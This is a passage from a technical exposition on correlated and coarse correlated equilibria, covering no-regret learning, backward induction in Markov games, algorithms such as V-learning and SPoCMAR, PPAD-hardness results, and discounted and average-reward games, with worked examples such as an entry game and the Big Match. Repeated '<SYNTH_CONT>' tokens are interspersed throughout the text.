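A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a rational solution, so the poker game's irrational Nash equilibrium cannot be the only solution to such a program. The game must therefore have other correlated equilibria, at least one of them rational. With two players and rational payoffs, a rational Nash equilibrium always exists.

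The linear proofs establish a weaker result, since they don't guarantee an equilibrium in which players act independently, but they lead directly to algorithms. Hart and Schmeidler also extended theirs to infinite games, including some that have no Nash equilibrium.

### Equilibria from learning

Players who repeat a game and learn from their mistakes provide another proof for the two correlated notions. Suppose that they play $T$ rounds. A player's regret is the most that they could have added to their total payoff by playing one fixed action in every round, with everyone else's play unchanged. Let $z_T(\boldsymbol a)$ be the fraction of rounds in which the joint action was $\boldsymbol a$. Player $i$'s regret for not having played $b$ throughout, divided by $T$, is

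$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(b,a^t_{-i})-u_i(\boldsymbol a^t)\big]=\sum_{\boldsymbol a}z_T(\boldsymbol a)\big[u_i(b,a_{-i})-u_i(\boldsymbol a)\big].$$

The right side is the challenger's score against $z_T$. So the coarse gap of the average play is the largest regret of any player, divided by the number of rounds.

For example, suppose two players play chicken ten times and choose (Top, Left) five times, (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left) twice each, and (Bottom, Right) once. Player 1 earns 48 in total. Always playing Top would also have earned 48, and always playing Bottom would have earned 49, so player 1's regret is 1. By symmetry, player 2's regret is also 1, so the average play over the ten rounds is a 0.1-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

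The same calculation shows that the largest swap regret divided by $T$ is the correlated gap, where swap regret allows replacement rules such as "Bottom whenever I played Top". *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (2025) states the version for players who randomise in each round, with the uniform mixture of their strategies over all rounds in place of $z_T$. The error is again proportional to regret divided by $T$.

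This proves existence if some learning rule's regret grows more slowly than $T$. The distributions $z_T$ all lie in a closed and bounded set, so some subsequence of them converges, and the limit has no positive gap. Farina adds that the minimax theorem follows from the existence of such rules, so learning can replace duality as the starting point.

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* gives a rule based on swap regret. Each player usually repeats their last action $j$. They switch to another action $k$ with a probability proportional to how much more they would have earned, on average, by playing $k$ whenever they had played $j$. If everyone follows this rule, the average play converges to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

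In a variant, the player draws actions directly from the stationary distribution of these switching probabilities. This distribution satisfies the balance condition from the existence proof, with the player's own regrets as the challenger's weights. The variant drives the player's regrets to zero however the other players behave, provided they randomise independently in each round.

Average play can converge to the set without settling on one equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell note that, under their original rule, it either converges to a pure Nash equilibrium or lies outside the set infinitely often while its distance to the set tends to zero.

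The rule also does not always lead to a Nash equilibrium. All players see the same history, which correlates their choices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which this correlation helps them, a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player gets −6 for a tie, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses uniformly at random, so they tie a third of the time and each get −2 on average. According to the paper, the average play of learners with no swap regret converges to an even mix of the six outcomes without a tie, which gives each player 0 on average.

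Standard rules bring the gap down at a rate of about $1/\sqrt T$, and newer ones achieve about $\log T/T$. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds that is roughly 0.0009 instead of 0.01. *Cautious Optimism* (2025) proves this rate for coarse correlated equilibrium in games with any number of players. For correlated equilibrium, *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) obtains a bound of order

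$$\frac{U_{\max}\,n^{3/2}m^{5/2}\log T}{T}$$

with $n$ players, $m$ actions each and payoffs of size up to $U_{\max}$, which the players need not know in advance.

*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* extends the $\log T/T$ rate to games with many steps, improving on the previous best of $\log^5T/T$. Ignoring constants, after a million rounds the older bound is about 0.5 and the newer one about 0.00001.

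## Building an equilibrium by backward induction

Backward induction builds an equilibrium of a Markov game from equilibria of its stage games. It starts at the last step, where each stage game is just the table of rewards because no steps follow, and works back to the first. The method works for Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and Daskalakis and colleagues list it as "folklore" for the coarse correlated case.

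### The algorithm

1. Set $V_{i,H+1}(s)=0$ for every player $i$ and state $s$.
2. At step $h$, starting with $h=H$, compute the payoffs of the stage game in every state:

$$Q_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)=r_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)+\sum_{s'}\mathbb P_h(s'\mid s,\boldsymbol a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s').$$

3. Choose an equilibrium $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ of that one-step game, either Nash, correlated or coarse correlated. Use the same notion in every stage game.
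4. Give the state its value under that equilibrium, $V_{i,h}(s)=\sum_{\boldsymbol a}\pi_h(\boldsymbol a\mid s)\,Q_{i,h}(s,\boldsymbol a)$.
5. Move to step $h-1$ and repeat from item 2, stopping after step 1.

Item 3 is always possible because every finite one-step game has equilibria of all three kinds. The output is a Markov policy, with one distribution over joint actions for each step and state. If the stage equilibria are Nash, each distribution is a product, so the players can draw their actions privately and the policy is a product policy.

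### Why the result is an equilibrium

By the Bellman equation, $V_{i,h}$ and $Q_{i,h}$ are the policy's value functions, so the algorithm solves the same stage games that the stage-game test uses. No player can gain by deviating in any of them, so the policy passes the test with δ = 0.

The induction behind the test then shows that no permitted deviation is profitable from any step or state. If player $i$ can't gain by deviating from step $h+1$ onwards, their payoffs at step $h$ are at most $Q_{i,h}$. Since $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)$ is an equilibrium of the stage game with payoffs $Q_{i,h}(s,\cdot)$, they can't gain by deviating at step $h$ either. Deviations that depend on the history do no better, because the policy is Markov.

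The policy therefore satisfies the equilibrium test at every step and state. Every Markov game with finitely many steps, states, players and actions has a Markov equilibrium of each kind, and the Nash one is a Markov perfect equilibrium. If the stage equilibria are only δ-approximate, the bound from the same test limits the error over the whole game to at most $H\delta$. Solving each stage game to within $\varepsilon/H$ therefore gives a gap of at most ε.

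### One huge game

A shorter proof of existence treats the whole Markov game as a single one-step game. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade note that this is possible for any Markov game, with each player's policies as the actions and the expected total rewards as the payoffs. In the entry game, player 1 has four deterministic policies and player 2 has two:

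| | Player 2 plans B | Player 2 plans S |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop, plan B** | 5/4, 0 | 5/4, 0 |
| **Stop, plan S** | 5/4, 0 | 5/4, 0 |
| **Enter, then B** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter, then S** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so its payoff table is finite and Nash's theorem gives it an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player privately draws one policy before play and follows it throughout. Any other policy is an average over rows or columns of the table, so no deviation increases a player's expected return from the start of the game. This short proof establishes existence but leaves out most of what backward induction provides.

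The proof guarantees only that the policy passes the test at the start. The table has infinitely many Nash equilibria. In one of them, player 1 enters and both players choose B. In all the others, player 1 stops and player 2 plans B with probability at most 5/8. One of these is the mismatch policy, in which player 1 plans B at $b$ and player 2 plans S. Nash's theorem does not single out any of these equilibria.

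The policy also need not be Markov, because a single random draw fixes a player's actions at every step. By Kuhn's theorem, a player who remembers the history can instead randomize separately at each step without changing the probability of any trajectory, but the action probabilities at each step generally depend on the history.

The table has to include history-dependent policies, because an equilibrium among Markov policies alone might not survive a deviation to a history-dependent one. When an opponent draws a Markov policy at random, each action gives some information about which policy was drawn, so the best response may depend on the history. Including these policies makes the table enormous. With three states, two players, two actions each and three steps, a player has 512 deterministic Markov policies but about $6\times10^{141}$ deterministic policies that can depend on the history.

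A correlated equilibrium of the huge game's table is an NFCE by definition, so every finite Markov game has an NFCE. But backward induction with arbitrary correlated equilibria in the stage games may not produce one, as in the entry game with the shared coin.

### Solving the entry game

In the entry game, backward induction begins at $b$. The stage game there has three Nash equilibria, which are (B,B), (S,S) and a mixed equilibrium in which player 1 chooses B with probability 2/3 and player 2 chooses B with probability 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, each player is indifferent between the two actions and has an expected payoff of 2/3.

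One step earlier, player 1 compares 5/4 from Stop with the value of $b$. Under (B,B) that value is 2, so player 1 enters and the players get (2, 1). It is 1 under (S,S) and 2/3 under the mixed equilibrium, so in both cases player 1 stops and the players get (5/4, 0). The game therefore has exactly three Markov perfect equilibria.

Correlated equilibria fill in the range between them. Suppose that the players use a shared signal at $b$ that selects (B,B) with probability $\lambda$ and (S,S) otherwise. The values at $b$ are

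$$V_1(b)=2\lambda+(1-\lambda)=1+\lambda,\qquad V_2(b)=\lambda+2(1-\lambda)=2-\lambda .$$

Player 1 is willing to enter when $1+\lambda\ge 5/4$, that is, when $\lambda\ge 1/4$. When $\lambda=1/4$, player 1 is indifferent, so any probability of entering completes an equilibrium.

| Equilibrium chosen at $b$ | Values at $b$ | Player 1's choice at the start | Values at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 2, 1 | Enter | 2, 1 |
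| Fair shared coin | 3/2, 3/2 | Enter | 3/2, 3/2 |
| Signal with λ = 1/4 | 5/4, 7/4 | Either | 5/4 for player 1, from 0 to 7/4 for player 2 |
| (S,S) | 1, 2 | Stop | 5/4, 0 |
| Mixed Nash | 2/3, 2/3 | Stop | 5/4, 0 |

Each player has two actions at $b$, so the coarse correlated equilibria of this stage game are the same as its correlated equilibria.

### What the choice of stage equilibrium decides

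The proof works for any choice in item 3, but the choice determines the players' payoffs and can change play at earlier steps. Song and colleagues note that Nash equilibria of a general-sum Markov game can have different values. In two-player zero-sum games, the values do not depend on the choice, because all equilibria of a zero-sum stage game have the same value.

Choosing a player's best stage equilibrium at every state doesn't always give that player the best equilibrium overall. Player 2 gets the most at $b$ from (S,S), but then player 1 stops and player 2 gets nothing. If $\lambda=1/4$ and player 1 resolves the tie by entering, player 2 gets 7/4. No equilibrium that passes the test at every state gives player 2 more, because the players' payoffs at $b$ sum to at most 3 and player 1 needs at least 5/4 to enter.

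The outcome can also change abruptly. If $\lambda$ falls slightly below 1/4, player 1 stops and player 2's payoff drops from 7/4 to 0, although the play planned at $b$ has hardly changed. A program that runs backward induction on estimated values may therefore return a very different equilibrium after a small change in the estimates. Its policy can still have a small gap, since player 1 loses almost nothing by entering when $\lambda$ is just below 1/4.

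The players also have to agree on the choice. Suppose each runs backward induction separately. Player 1 selects (B,B) at $b$ and enters, while player 2 selects (S,S). Player 1 then plays B and player 2 plays S, and both get 0 because they are following different Markov perfect equilibria.

### Equilibria that backward induction misses

For Nash and correlated equilibrium, backward induction can reach every Markov policy that passes the exact every-state test, if we allow all choices in item 3, because such a policy is an equilibrium in each of its own stage games. It misses equilibria that fail the test at some state, equilibria that are not Markov, and some coarse correlated equilibria.

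Many Nash equilibria of the entry game fail the test at $b$. For example, if player 1 stops and player 2 plans to play B with probability 1/2, neither player can gain by deviating when play begins at the start. But player 2 does not play B with probability 1/2 in any Nash equilibrium at $b$, so backward induction never produces this policy.

A shared signal that links two steps can achieve payoffs that no Markov equilibrium from backward induction achieves. Suppose a single coin toss selects either "Enter, (B,B)" or "Stop, (S,S)" for the whole game. This is a correlated equilibrium with payoffs of 13/8 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2. In a policy built by backward induction, player 1 ever stops only if entering gives no more than the 5/4 from stopping, and then gets exactly 5/4. Player 1 must therefore always enter to get 13/8. But player 2 would then get at least 2/3, more than the 1/2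 from the coin policy, because each player can guarantee 2/3 at $b$ by randomising suitably. The players can still recover the coin policy by tossing a coin between two runs of the algorithm, because both halves of the policy come from backward induction.

Threats that depend on earlier actions are also out of reach. Suppose that two players first play this game:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
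| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 5/2 |
| **Defect** | 5/2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Then, in a state that is the same whatever they did, each chooses x or y. Both get 2 if they match on x, both get 1 if they match on y, and both get 0 otherwise. Any equilibrium that backward induction selects at the second step adds the same amount to every cell of the first table. Defecting is therefore still better at the first step whatever the other player does, so both defect and each gets at most 1 + 2 = 3.

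The players can get 4 each by cooperating in the first step, then playing x in the second if both cooperated and y otherwise. A player who defects gets 5/2 in the first step but only 1 in the second, for a total of 7/2. Both playing y is a Nash equilibrium of the second step, so neither player gains by abandoning the punishment. Neither player can gain by deviating from this policy after any history, but the policy isn't Markov.

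Backward induction can find such policies if we enlarge the state. If the second step had one state for "both cooperated" and another for every other outcome, backward induction could choose x in the first state and y in the second, making cooperation an equilibrium of the first stage game. Recording the whole history in the state would allow every such threat, but the number of states would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

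Backward induction can miss Markov policies that satisfy the coarse correlated equilibrium condition at every state. The matching-and-bonus game has such a policy when the bonus comes first. That policy fails the stage-game test, so item 3 never selects it.

### The cost when the game is known

Backward induction solves one stage game for each step and state, or $HS$ in all, which is 1,000 for a game with 10 steps and 100 states. Computing their payoffs takes about $HS^2|\mathcal A|$ multiplications per player, the same as one pass of the test described earlier, so the three notions differ mainly in how much computation item 3 takes.

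Item 3 is PPAD-hard for Nash equilibrium, even with two players. Liu and colleagues point out that an algorithm that solves for a Nash equilibrium in every stage game is therefore not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves their stage games.

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria of any one-step game are the solutions of a linear program. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions, so there are $\prod_i A_i$ of them, where $A_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$. They must be non-negative, sum to one and satisfy the equilibrium inequalities counted earlier. With ten actions per player, the size of each program is:

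| Players | Unknown probabilities | Coarse inequalities | Correlated inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 50 | 450 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 100 | 900 |

The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of players, but so does the reward table that describes the game. The running time is therefore polynomial in the size of the description. Exact fractions can become longer with each step, but rounding the values adds only a small error per step.

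Each of these linear programs has a solution at a corner of its feasible set. If the program has m equilibrium inequalities, a corner solution gives positive probability to at most m + 1 joint actions. With ten players and ten actions each, a coarse correlated equilibrium at a corner uses at most 101 of the ten billion joint actions.

A linear program can also maximise an objective, such as the players' total payoff in the stage game, without adding unknowns or inequalities. However, what is best in each stage game may not be best from the start, as player 2's payoffs in the entry game show.

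### Learning an unknown game by backward induction

If the players don't know the transition probabilities, they have to learn them by playing. Liu and colleagues' algorithm for this, Multi-Nash-VI, runs backward induction on an estimate of the game before every episode:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from how often each next state has followed each state and joint action.
2. Work backwards and compute two estimates of every stage payoff, one too high and one too low. The difference comes from a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{SH^2/t}$, where $t$ is the number of times the players have tried that joint action in that state.
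3. In each state, choose an equilibrium of the stage game with the high payoffs. The high payoffs make joint actions that players have rarely tried look attractive, so players explore them.
4. Play one episode with the resulting policy and update the counts.
5. After the last episode, output the policy for which the high and low estimates at the start were closest.

With high probability, the high estimate is at least what any deviator could earn and the low estimate is at most what the policy earns. Their difference is therefore an upper bound on the policy's gap from the start. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an ε-approximate equilibrium takes

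$$\frac{H^4S^2\prod_iA_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes for any of the three notions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed start state. The Nash version needs no more episodes than the other two but may need far more computing time. In all three versions the output is a single Markov policy. The product of the action counts appears because the algorithm estimates the consequences of every joint action separately.

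Liu and colleagues also give a variant of the algorithm in which the players explore without seeing any rewards, and only afterwards receive the rewards and solve the estimated game. The variant needs a number of episodes of the same order, which grows only logarithmically with the number of reward functions that the players want to handle. Any Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the estimated game is then an ε-approximate equilibrium of the same kind in the true game.

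For two players with $A$ and $B$ actions, any method that explores without rewards provably needs at least on the order of $H^2SAB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. An algorithm can therefore replace the product $AB$ with the sum $A+B$ only if it receives rewards while it explores.

### V-learning

Jin and colleagues avoid the product by never estimating the value of a joint action. In their method, V-learning, each player keeps one value per step and state. On the $t$-th visit to state $s$ at step $h$, the player receives reward $r_h$, moves to $s'$, and updates

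$$V_h(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)V_h(s)+\alpha_t\big(r_h+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\big),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

where $\beta_t$ is a bonus that encourages exploration. This is a noisy form of item 4 of backward induction, with a running average over actual visits in place of an exact average over joint actions. A learning rule with low regret replaces the linear program of item 3. Each player runs one copy of the rule for every step and state.

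The rule must have low regret against fixed actions to give a coarse correlated equilibrium, and low swap regret to give a correlated equilibrium. Low swap regret is harder to achieve and multiplies the number of episodes by $A=\max_iA_i$. The table below compares the bounds, again without constants and logarithmic factors. The last column is for ten players with ten actions each, $H=10$, $S=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

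| Method | Target | Episodes | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Nash-VI | Nash, CE or CCE | $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ | Markov | $10^{20}$ |
| V-learning | CE | $H^5SA^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Non-Markov | $10^{11}$ |
| V-learning | CCE | $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ | Non-Markov | $10^{10}$ |
| Lower bound | Any of the three | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | Any | $10^8$ |

Jin and colleagues attribute one of the two extra factors of $H$ in the coarse bound to the running average, and expect a sharper analysis of regret to remove the other. Song and colleagues independently reached the same rate for coarse equilibrium, but their rate for correlated equilibrium is worse by one factor of $H$.

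V-learning has a larger bound on the number of episodes needed for a coarse equilibrium than Multi-Nash-VI when $S\prod_iA_i$ is less than $HA$. With two players, two actions each, ten states and 100 steps, the bound for Multi-Nash-VI is about a fifth as large.

V-learning can learn correlated and coarse correlated equilibria without a number of samples exponential in the number of players, but no algorithm can do this for Nash equilibrium. Song and colleagues cite a lower bound by Rubinstein and others showing that even an approximate Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many samples to learn, including in one-step games with two actions per player and no noise in the payoffs. Because the bound is on samples rather than computing time, faster computers or better algorithms for PPAD problems would not remove it.

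### The form of V-learning's output

V-learning's output policy is the mixture of training policies described earlier, in which the players play the policy from a randomly drawn training episode at each step. The draw at one step affects which policies are available at the next, so the mixture isn't Markov.

Storing the training policies saves space only when there are enough players, because the records also grow with the number of training episodes. In the example above, the coarse version would store $10^{15}$ numbers, more than the $10^{13}$ in a full table of joint probabilities. With fifteen players, the full table would have $10^{18}$ entries and V-learning would store about $1.5\times10^{15}$ numbers.

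Daskalakis and colleagues remove the nested mixture with SPoCMAR, an algorithm that learns a Markov coarse correlated equilibrium. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in all the parameters of the game and linear in the number of players. Earlier algorithms that output a Markov policy needed exponentially many samples. Players can run SPoCMAR separately if they share a source of random numbers.

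In a one-step game, the average of low-regret play is already an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, so the players need no such step after training. Foster, Golowich and Kakade prove that this does not carry over to Markov games, where regret compares a player's total reward with that of the best single policy in hindsight. Unless PPAD-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can take a two-player Markov game and produce a sequence of Markov product policies under which every player's regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. V-learning runs in polynomial time and plays such policies during training, so under the same assumption its training play does not have low regret in this sense.

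The result extends to history-dependent product policies in three-player games, under a slightly stronger assumption. If the game is unknown, any algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players, however much computing time it has.

Their proof shows that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only a few product policies is hard. Backward induction and V-learning are still efficient because neither produces such a mixture. Backward induction outputs a Markov correlated policy, which makes a new joint draw in every state, and V-learning's output can combine policies from different training episodes at different steps. Either output can therefore mix a number of whole-game policies that is exponential in the number of steps.

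### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Yorulmaz and Başar prove a $\log T/T$ convergence rate to coarse correlated equilibrium in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, where $T$ counts iterations, not sampled episodes. In each iteration, every player updates their policy in every state, then updates the values from the last step back to the first. Two oracles give each player the average reward and the transition probabilities that each of their actions would produce against the others' current policies. An episode of V-learning, by contrast, gives a player one noisy sample at each step. The number of iterations needed to reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$, and V-learning's number of episodes grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, but the two counts are not directly comparable.

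Their bound also grows only with the square of the logarithm of $A$, the largest number of actions. The best rate for correlated equilibrium has the same dependence on $T$ but grows as $A^{2.5}$. With 100 actions, the two factors are about 21 and 100,000. As in V-learning, the output is a mixture of past policies, with a new draw at each step.

*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (Huang, Mu and Chen, 2026) studies games in which a player's reward depends only on their own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as total demand in a market. Its version of V-learning divides the visits to each state into stages, holds the value estimates fixed within a stage, and adjusts the length of the next stage based on how much the summary fluctuated. The bound is the same $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ as for general games, so the theory does not yet show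 a benefit from the special structure.

Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, considers players who don't trust the transition probabilities. Each player $i$ judges a policy by its worst-case return when the probabilities may shift by up to a distance $\rho_i$ after every state and joint action. Wang's algorithm finds an ε-approximate robust coarse equilibrium with about

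$$\frac{SAH^5D^4}{\varepsilon^4}\quad\text{samples, where}\quad D=\max_i\min\{H,1/\rho_i\}.$$

The bound depends on the largest action count instead of the product of the action counts. The output is a Markov policy that passes the test from every initial state. But the algorithm needs known rewards and a simulator that can sample the next state after any state and joint action, so it never has to reach a state by playing. It also scales worse with precision, since halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 16 rather than 4.

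With a simulator and non-robust players, the best-understood algorithm is Q-FTRL. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it needs the fewest samples possible, up to logarithmic factors, to find a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. For coarse correlated equilibrium in general-sum games, its sample bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts, while the lower bound grows only with the largest. The survey conjectures that the lower bound is tight, because V-learning achieves linear dependence on the largest action count, although the number of samples it needs grows faster than necessary with the horizon. Whether any algorithm can combine this linear dependence with optimal dependence on the horizon is open.

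## What happens without a last step or with infinitely many actions

Backward induction needs a last step and a finite stage game in every state. Without these, whether an equilibrium exists can depend on how players value the distant future, which policies they may use, and which of the three equilibrium notions we use.

### Discounting instead of a last step

In a discounted game, play goes on forever and the reward at step $h$ is multiplied by $\gamma^{h-1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Expected total rewards are the same as in a version of Shapley's model where play stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, so they stay finite. Backward induction has no last step to start from, and the value of a state depends on later play, which in turn depends on the values of states.

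A stop-or-pass game shows the circularity. Player 1 moves in state A and player 2 in state B. The player who moves can pass, which gives both players a reward of 0 and hands the move to the other player, or stop, which ends play. Stopping in A gives a reward of 1 to player 1 and −4 to player 2, and stopping in B gives them 4 and −1. Let $\gamma=1/2$.

If player 2 stops at B, player 1 prefers passing at A (worth $\tfrac12\cdot4=2$) to stopping (worth 1). If player 1 passes, player 2 prefers passing forever (worth 0) to stopping (worth −1). But if player 2 passes, player 1 prefers to stop, and then player 2 prefers to stop too, because −1 is better than $\tfrac12\cdot(-4)=-2$. So under every pair of deterministic stationary policies, some player gains by deviating in at least one state. In the only stationary equilibrium, each player stops with probability 3/7. Passing is then worth $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac37\cdot4+\tfrac47\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1\big)=1$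 to player 1, the same as stopping. The same calculation gives −1 for player 2, again the same as stopping.

Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, proved that a stationary Nash equilibrium always exists when the players, states and actions are finite in number. Each player may have a separate discount factor $\gamma_i$. Fink's players minimise costs, but the argument is the same for rewards:

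1. Fix a stationary product policy $x$, and let $v_i(s)$ be a guess at the most that player $i$ can earn from state $s$ while the others play $x_{-i}$. Update the guess by choosing the best action now and collecting the guessed values afterwards:

$$(T_xv)_i(s)=\max_b\sum_{a_{-i}}x_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,b,a_{-i})+\gamma_i\sum_{s'}\mathbb P(s'\mid s,b,a_{-i})\,v_i(s')\Big].$$

2. If two guesses for player $i$ differ by at most $d$, their updates differ by at most $\gamma_i d$. Repeated updating therefore leads every guess to the same limit $\beta(x)$, which holds the true best-response values. These values vary continuously with $x$.
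3. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the set of stationary product policies in which every player, in every state, uses only actions that attain the maximum when $v=\beta(x)$. This set is closed, and it is convex because a mixture of best actions is also best.
4. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a policy $x$ that belongs to $\varphi(x)$. In it, every player's policy is a best response from every state.

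As with any Markov policy, history-dependent deviations gain nothing either.

In the stop-or-pass game, suppose player 2 stops with probability 1/2. If both players pass, play takes two steps to return to A, so the discount applies twice. If player 1 always passes, the value $v$ of A to player 1 solves $v=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12v\big)$, which gives $v=8/7$. This is more than the 1 from stopping, so $\varphi$ returns only "pass" for player 1. If player 2 stops with probability 3/7, stopping and passing are equally good for player 1, so $\varphi$ returns every probability of stopping. The proof needs Kakutani's theorem instead of Brouwer's because $\varphi$ can return a set of strategies instead of a single one.

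Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allowed infinite action sets if they are compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. The number of states is still finite, and a stopping probability with a positive lower bound replaces the discount factor. Takahashi obtained the values and policies together as one fixed point. Fink remarks that the result for finite action sets extends to countably many states if payoffs are bounded.

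### Stationary equilibria exist but are hard to find

A stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium, so those exist too. The coarse kind is easy to compute in some special cases. Linear programming finds one in a one-step game, and when there is only one player, efficient methods find an optimal stationary policy.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, for some constant ε, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary policy whose coarse gap is at most ε in every state, even with two players, $\gamma=1/2$ and only one player acting in each state. When only one player acts, correlation has no effect on rewards or transitions, so the coarse problem is as hard as the Nash problem.

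The stop-or-pass game illustrates part of how the proof works. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if player 1 stops with probability exactly 3/7, a number determined by the payoffs. Daskalakis and colleagues build small groups of states in which equilibrium forces the probability at one state to be a chosen function of the probabilities at other states. Joined together, these groups simulate a circuit whose gates can feed back into one another, and finding consistent values for such a circuit is PPAD-hard.

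If the policy only has to be an approximate equilibrium from the start of the game, they prove hardness for an ε that shrinks in proportion to $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states. Hardness at a constant ε depends on a conjecture, known as PCP for PPAD, that satisfying most of the circuit's gates is as hard as satisfying them all. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) proves that the two-player problem is in PPAD, which makes it PPAD-complete.

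In all these constructions, control passes back and forth between the players. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* that the problem stays PPAD-complete when one player controls every transition. This holds even with two players and two actions each, for any fixed discount factor from 1/16 up to 1. This result is stronger because both players now affect the rewards and a coarse equilibrium need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium.

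Each state of the game stands for one variable of a circuit. The second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, and the controller earns 1 whenever the second player plays action 1. The variable counts as 1 if the second player plays action 1 with probability at least 3/4, and as 0 if that probability is at most 1/4.

To make state $v$ the negation of state $u$, the construction has the controller's action 0 at $v$ lead to $u$ and action 1 lead to an end state worth 1/2 to the controller. It uses $\gamma=1/16$ and multiplies values by $1-\gamma$ so that they lie between 0 and 1. If $u$ is 0, it is worth at most $\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac{19}{64}$ to the controller, who therefore almost always plays action 1 at $v$. The second player copies this to earn the matching reward, so $v$ is 1. If $u$ is 1, it is worth at least 45/64, so the controller almost always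 plays action 0 and $v$ is 0. The rest of the circuit uses two other kinds of gate.

The duality proof for one-step games doesn't extend to stationary policies, because a player's gain in one state depends on the values of later states, which depend on the same policy. Farina and colleagues argue that a simple repair is unlikely, since it would imply an unexpected inclusion between classes of computational problems.

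The problem becomes easy in single-controller games if one shared random seed may select a stationary policy before play. Low-regret learning then efficiently finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind, though the resulting joint policy is not Markov.

### Truncating the game

The other way round the hardness, which works for every discounted game, is to let the policy depend on the step. Pretend that the game ends after

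$$H=\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, rounded up, and run backward induction. Since $\gamma^H\le e^{-(1-\gamma)H}\le\varepsilon$, everything after step $H$ is worth at most ε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values are again multiplied by $1-\gamma$. An exact equilibrium of the truncated game is therefore an ε-approximate equilibrium of the original game, whatever the players do after step $H$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $H$ is 461, so the policy needs 461 distributions per state instead of one. For correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium the computation takes polynomial time, while Nash equilibrium remains hard because of its stage games.

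In the stop-or-pass game, backward induction gives:

| Steps left | Player 1 at A | Player 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Pass |
| 2 | Stop | Stop |
| 3 | Pass | Stop |
| 4 | Pass | Pass |

With five steps left, the table repeats from its first row. The policy does not converge to the stationary equilibrium as the horizon grows, and it never randomises. Play after the first eight steps can change either player's payoff by at most $4\gamma^8=1/64$, so the eight-step policy has a gap of at most 1/64. Repeating the four rows forever gives an exact equilibrium.

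If the players must learn the game by playing, Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm SPoCMAR needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{S^3\max_iA_i}{(1-\gamma)^{10}\,\varepsilon^3},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, but at $\gamma=0.99$ the factor that contains the discount is $10^{20}$.

### Long-run average reward

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the truncation point grows without bound. Players who care only about their average reward over an endless game give no weight to the rewards from any fixed number of initial steps. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) notes that these average-reward games may have no stationary Nash equilibrium.

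The standard example is the Big Match, a two-player zero-sum game that Gillette introduced in 1957. Every day player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1 and player 1 guesses the pick, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The game continues until player 1 first guesses 1, after which that day's payoff repeats forever.

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin every day. With a known last day, player 1 can also secure 1/2, by guessing 1 with probability $1/(k+1)$ when $k$ days remain. Without a last day this rule is unavailable, and no rule that depends only on the day does better than 0:

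- Player 2 picks 0 every day until the chance that player 1 will ever guess 1 from then on is below some small δ. If player 1 guesses 1 during this time, the guess is wrong and player 1 gets 0 forever.
- From then on, player 2 picks 1 every day. Player 1 keeps guessing 0 and being wrong, except with probability less than δ.

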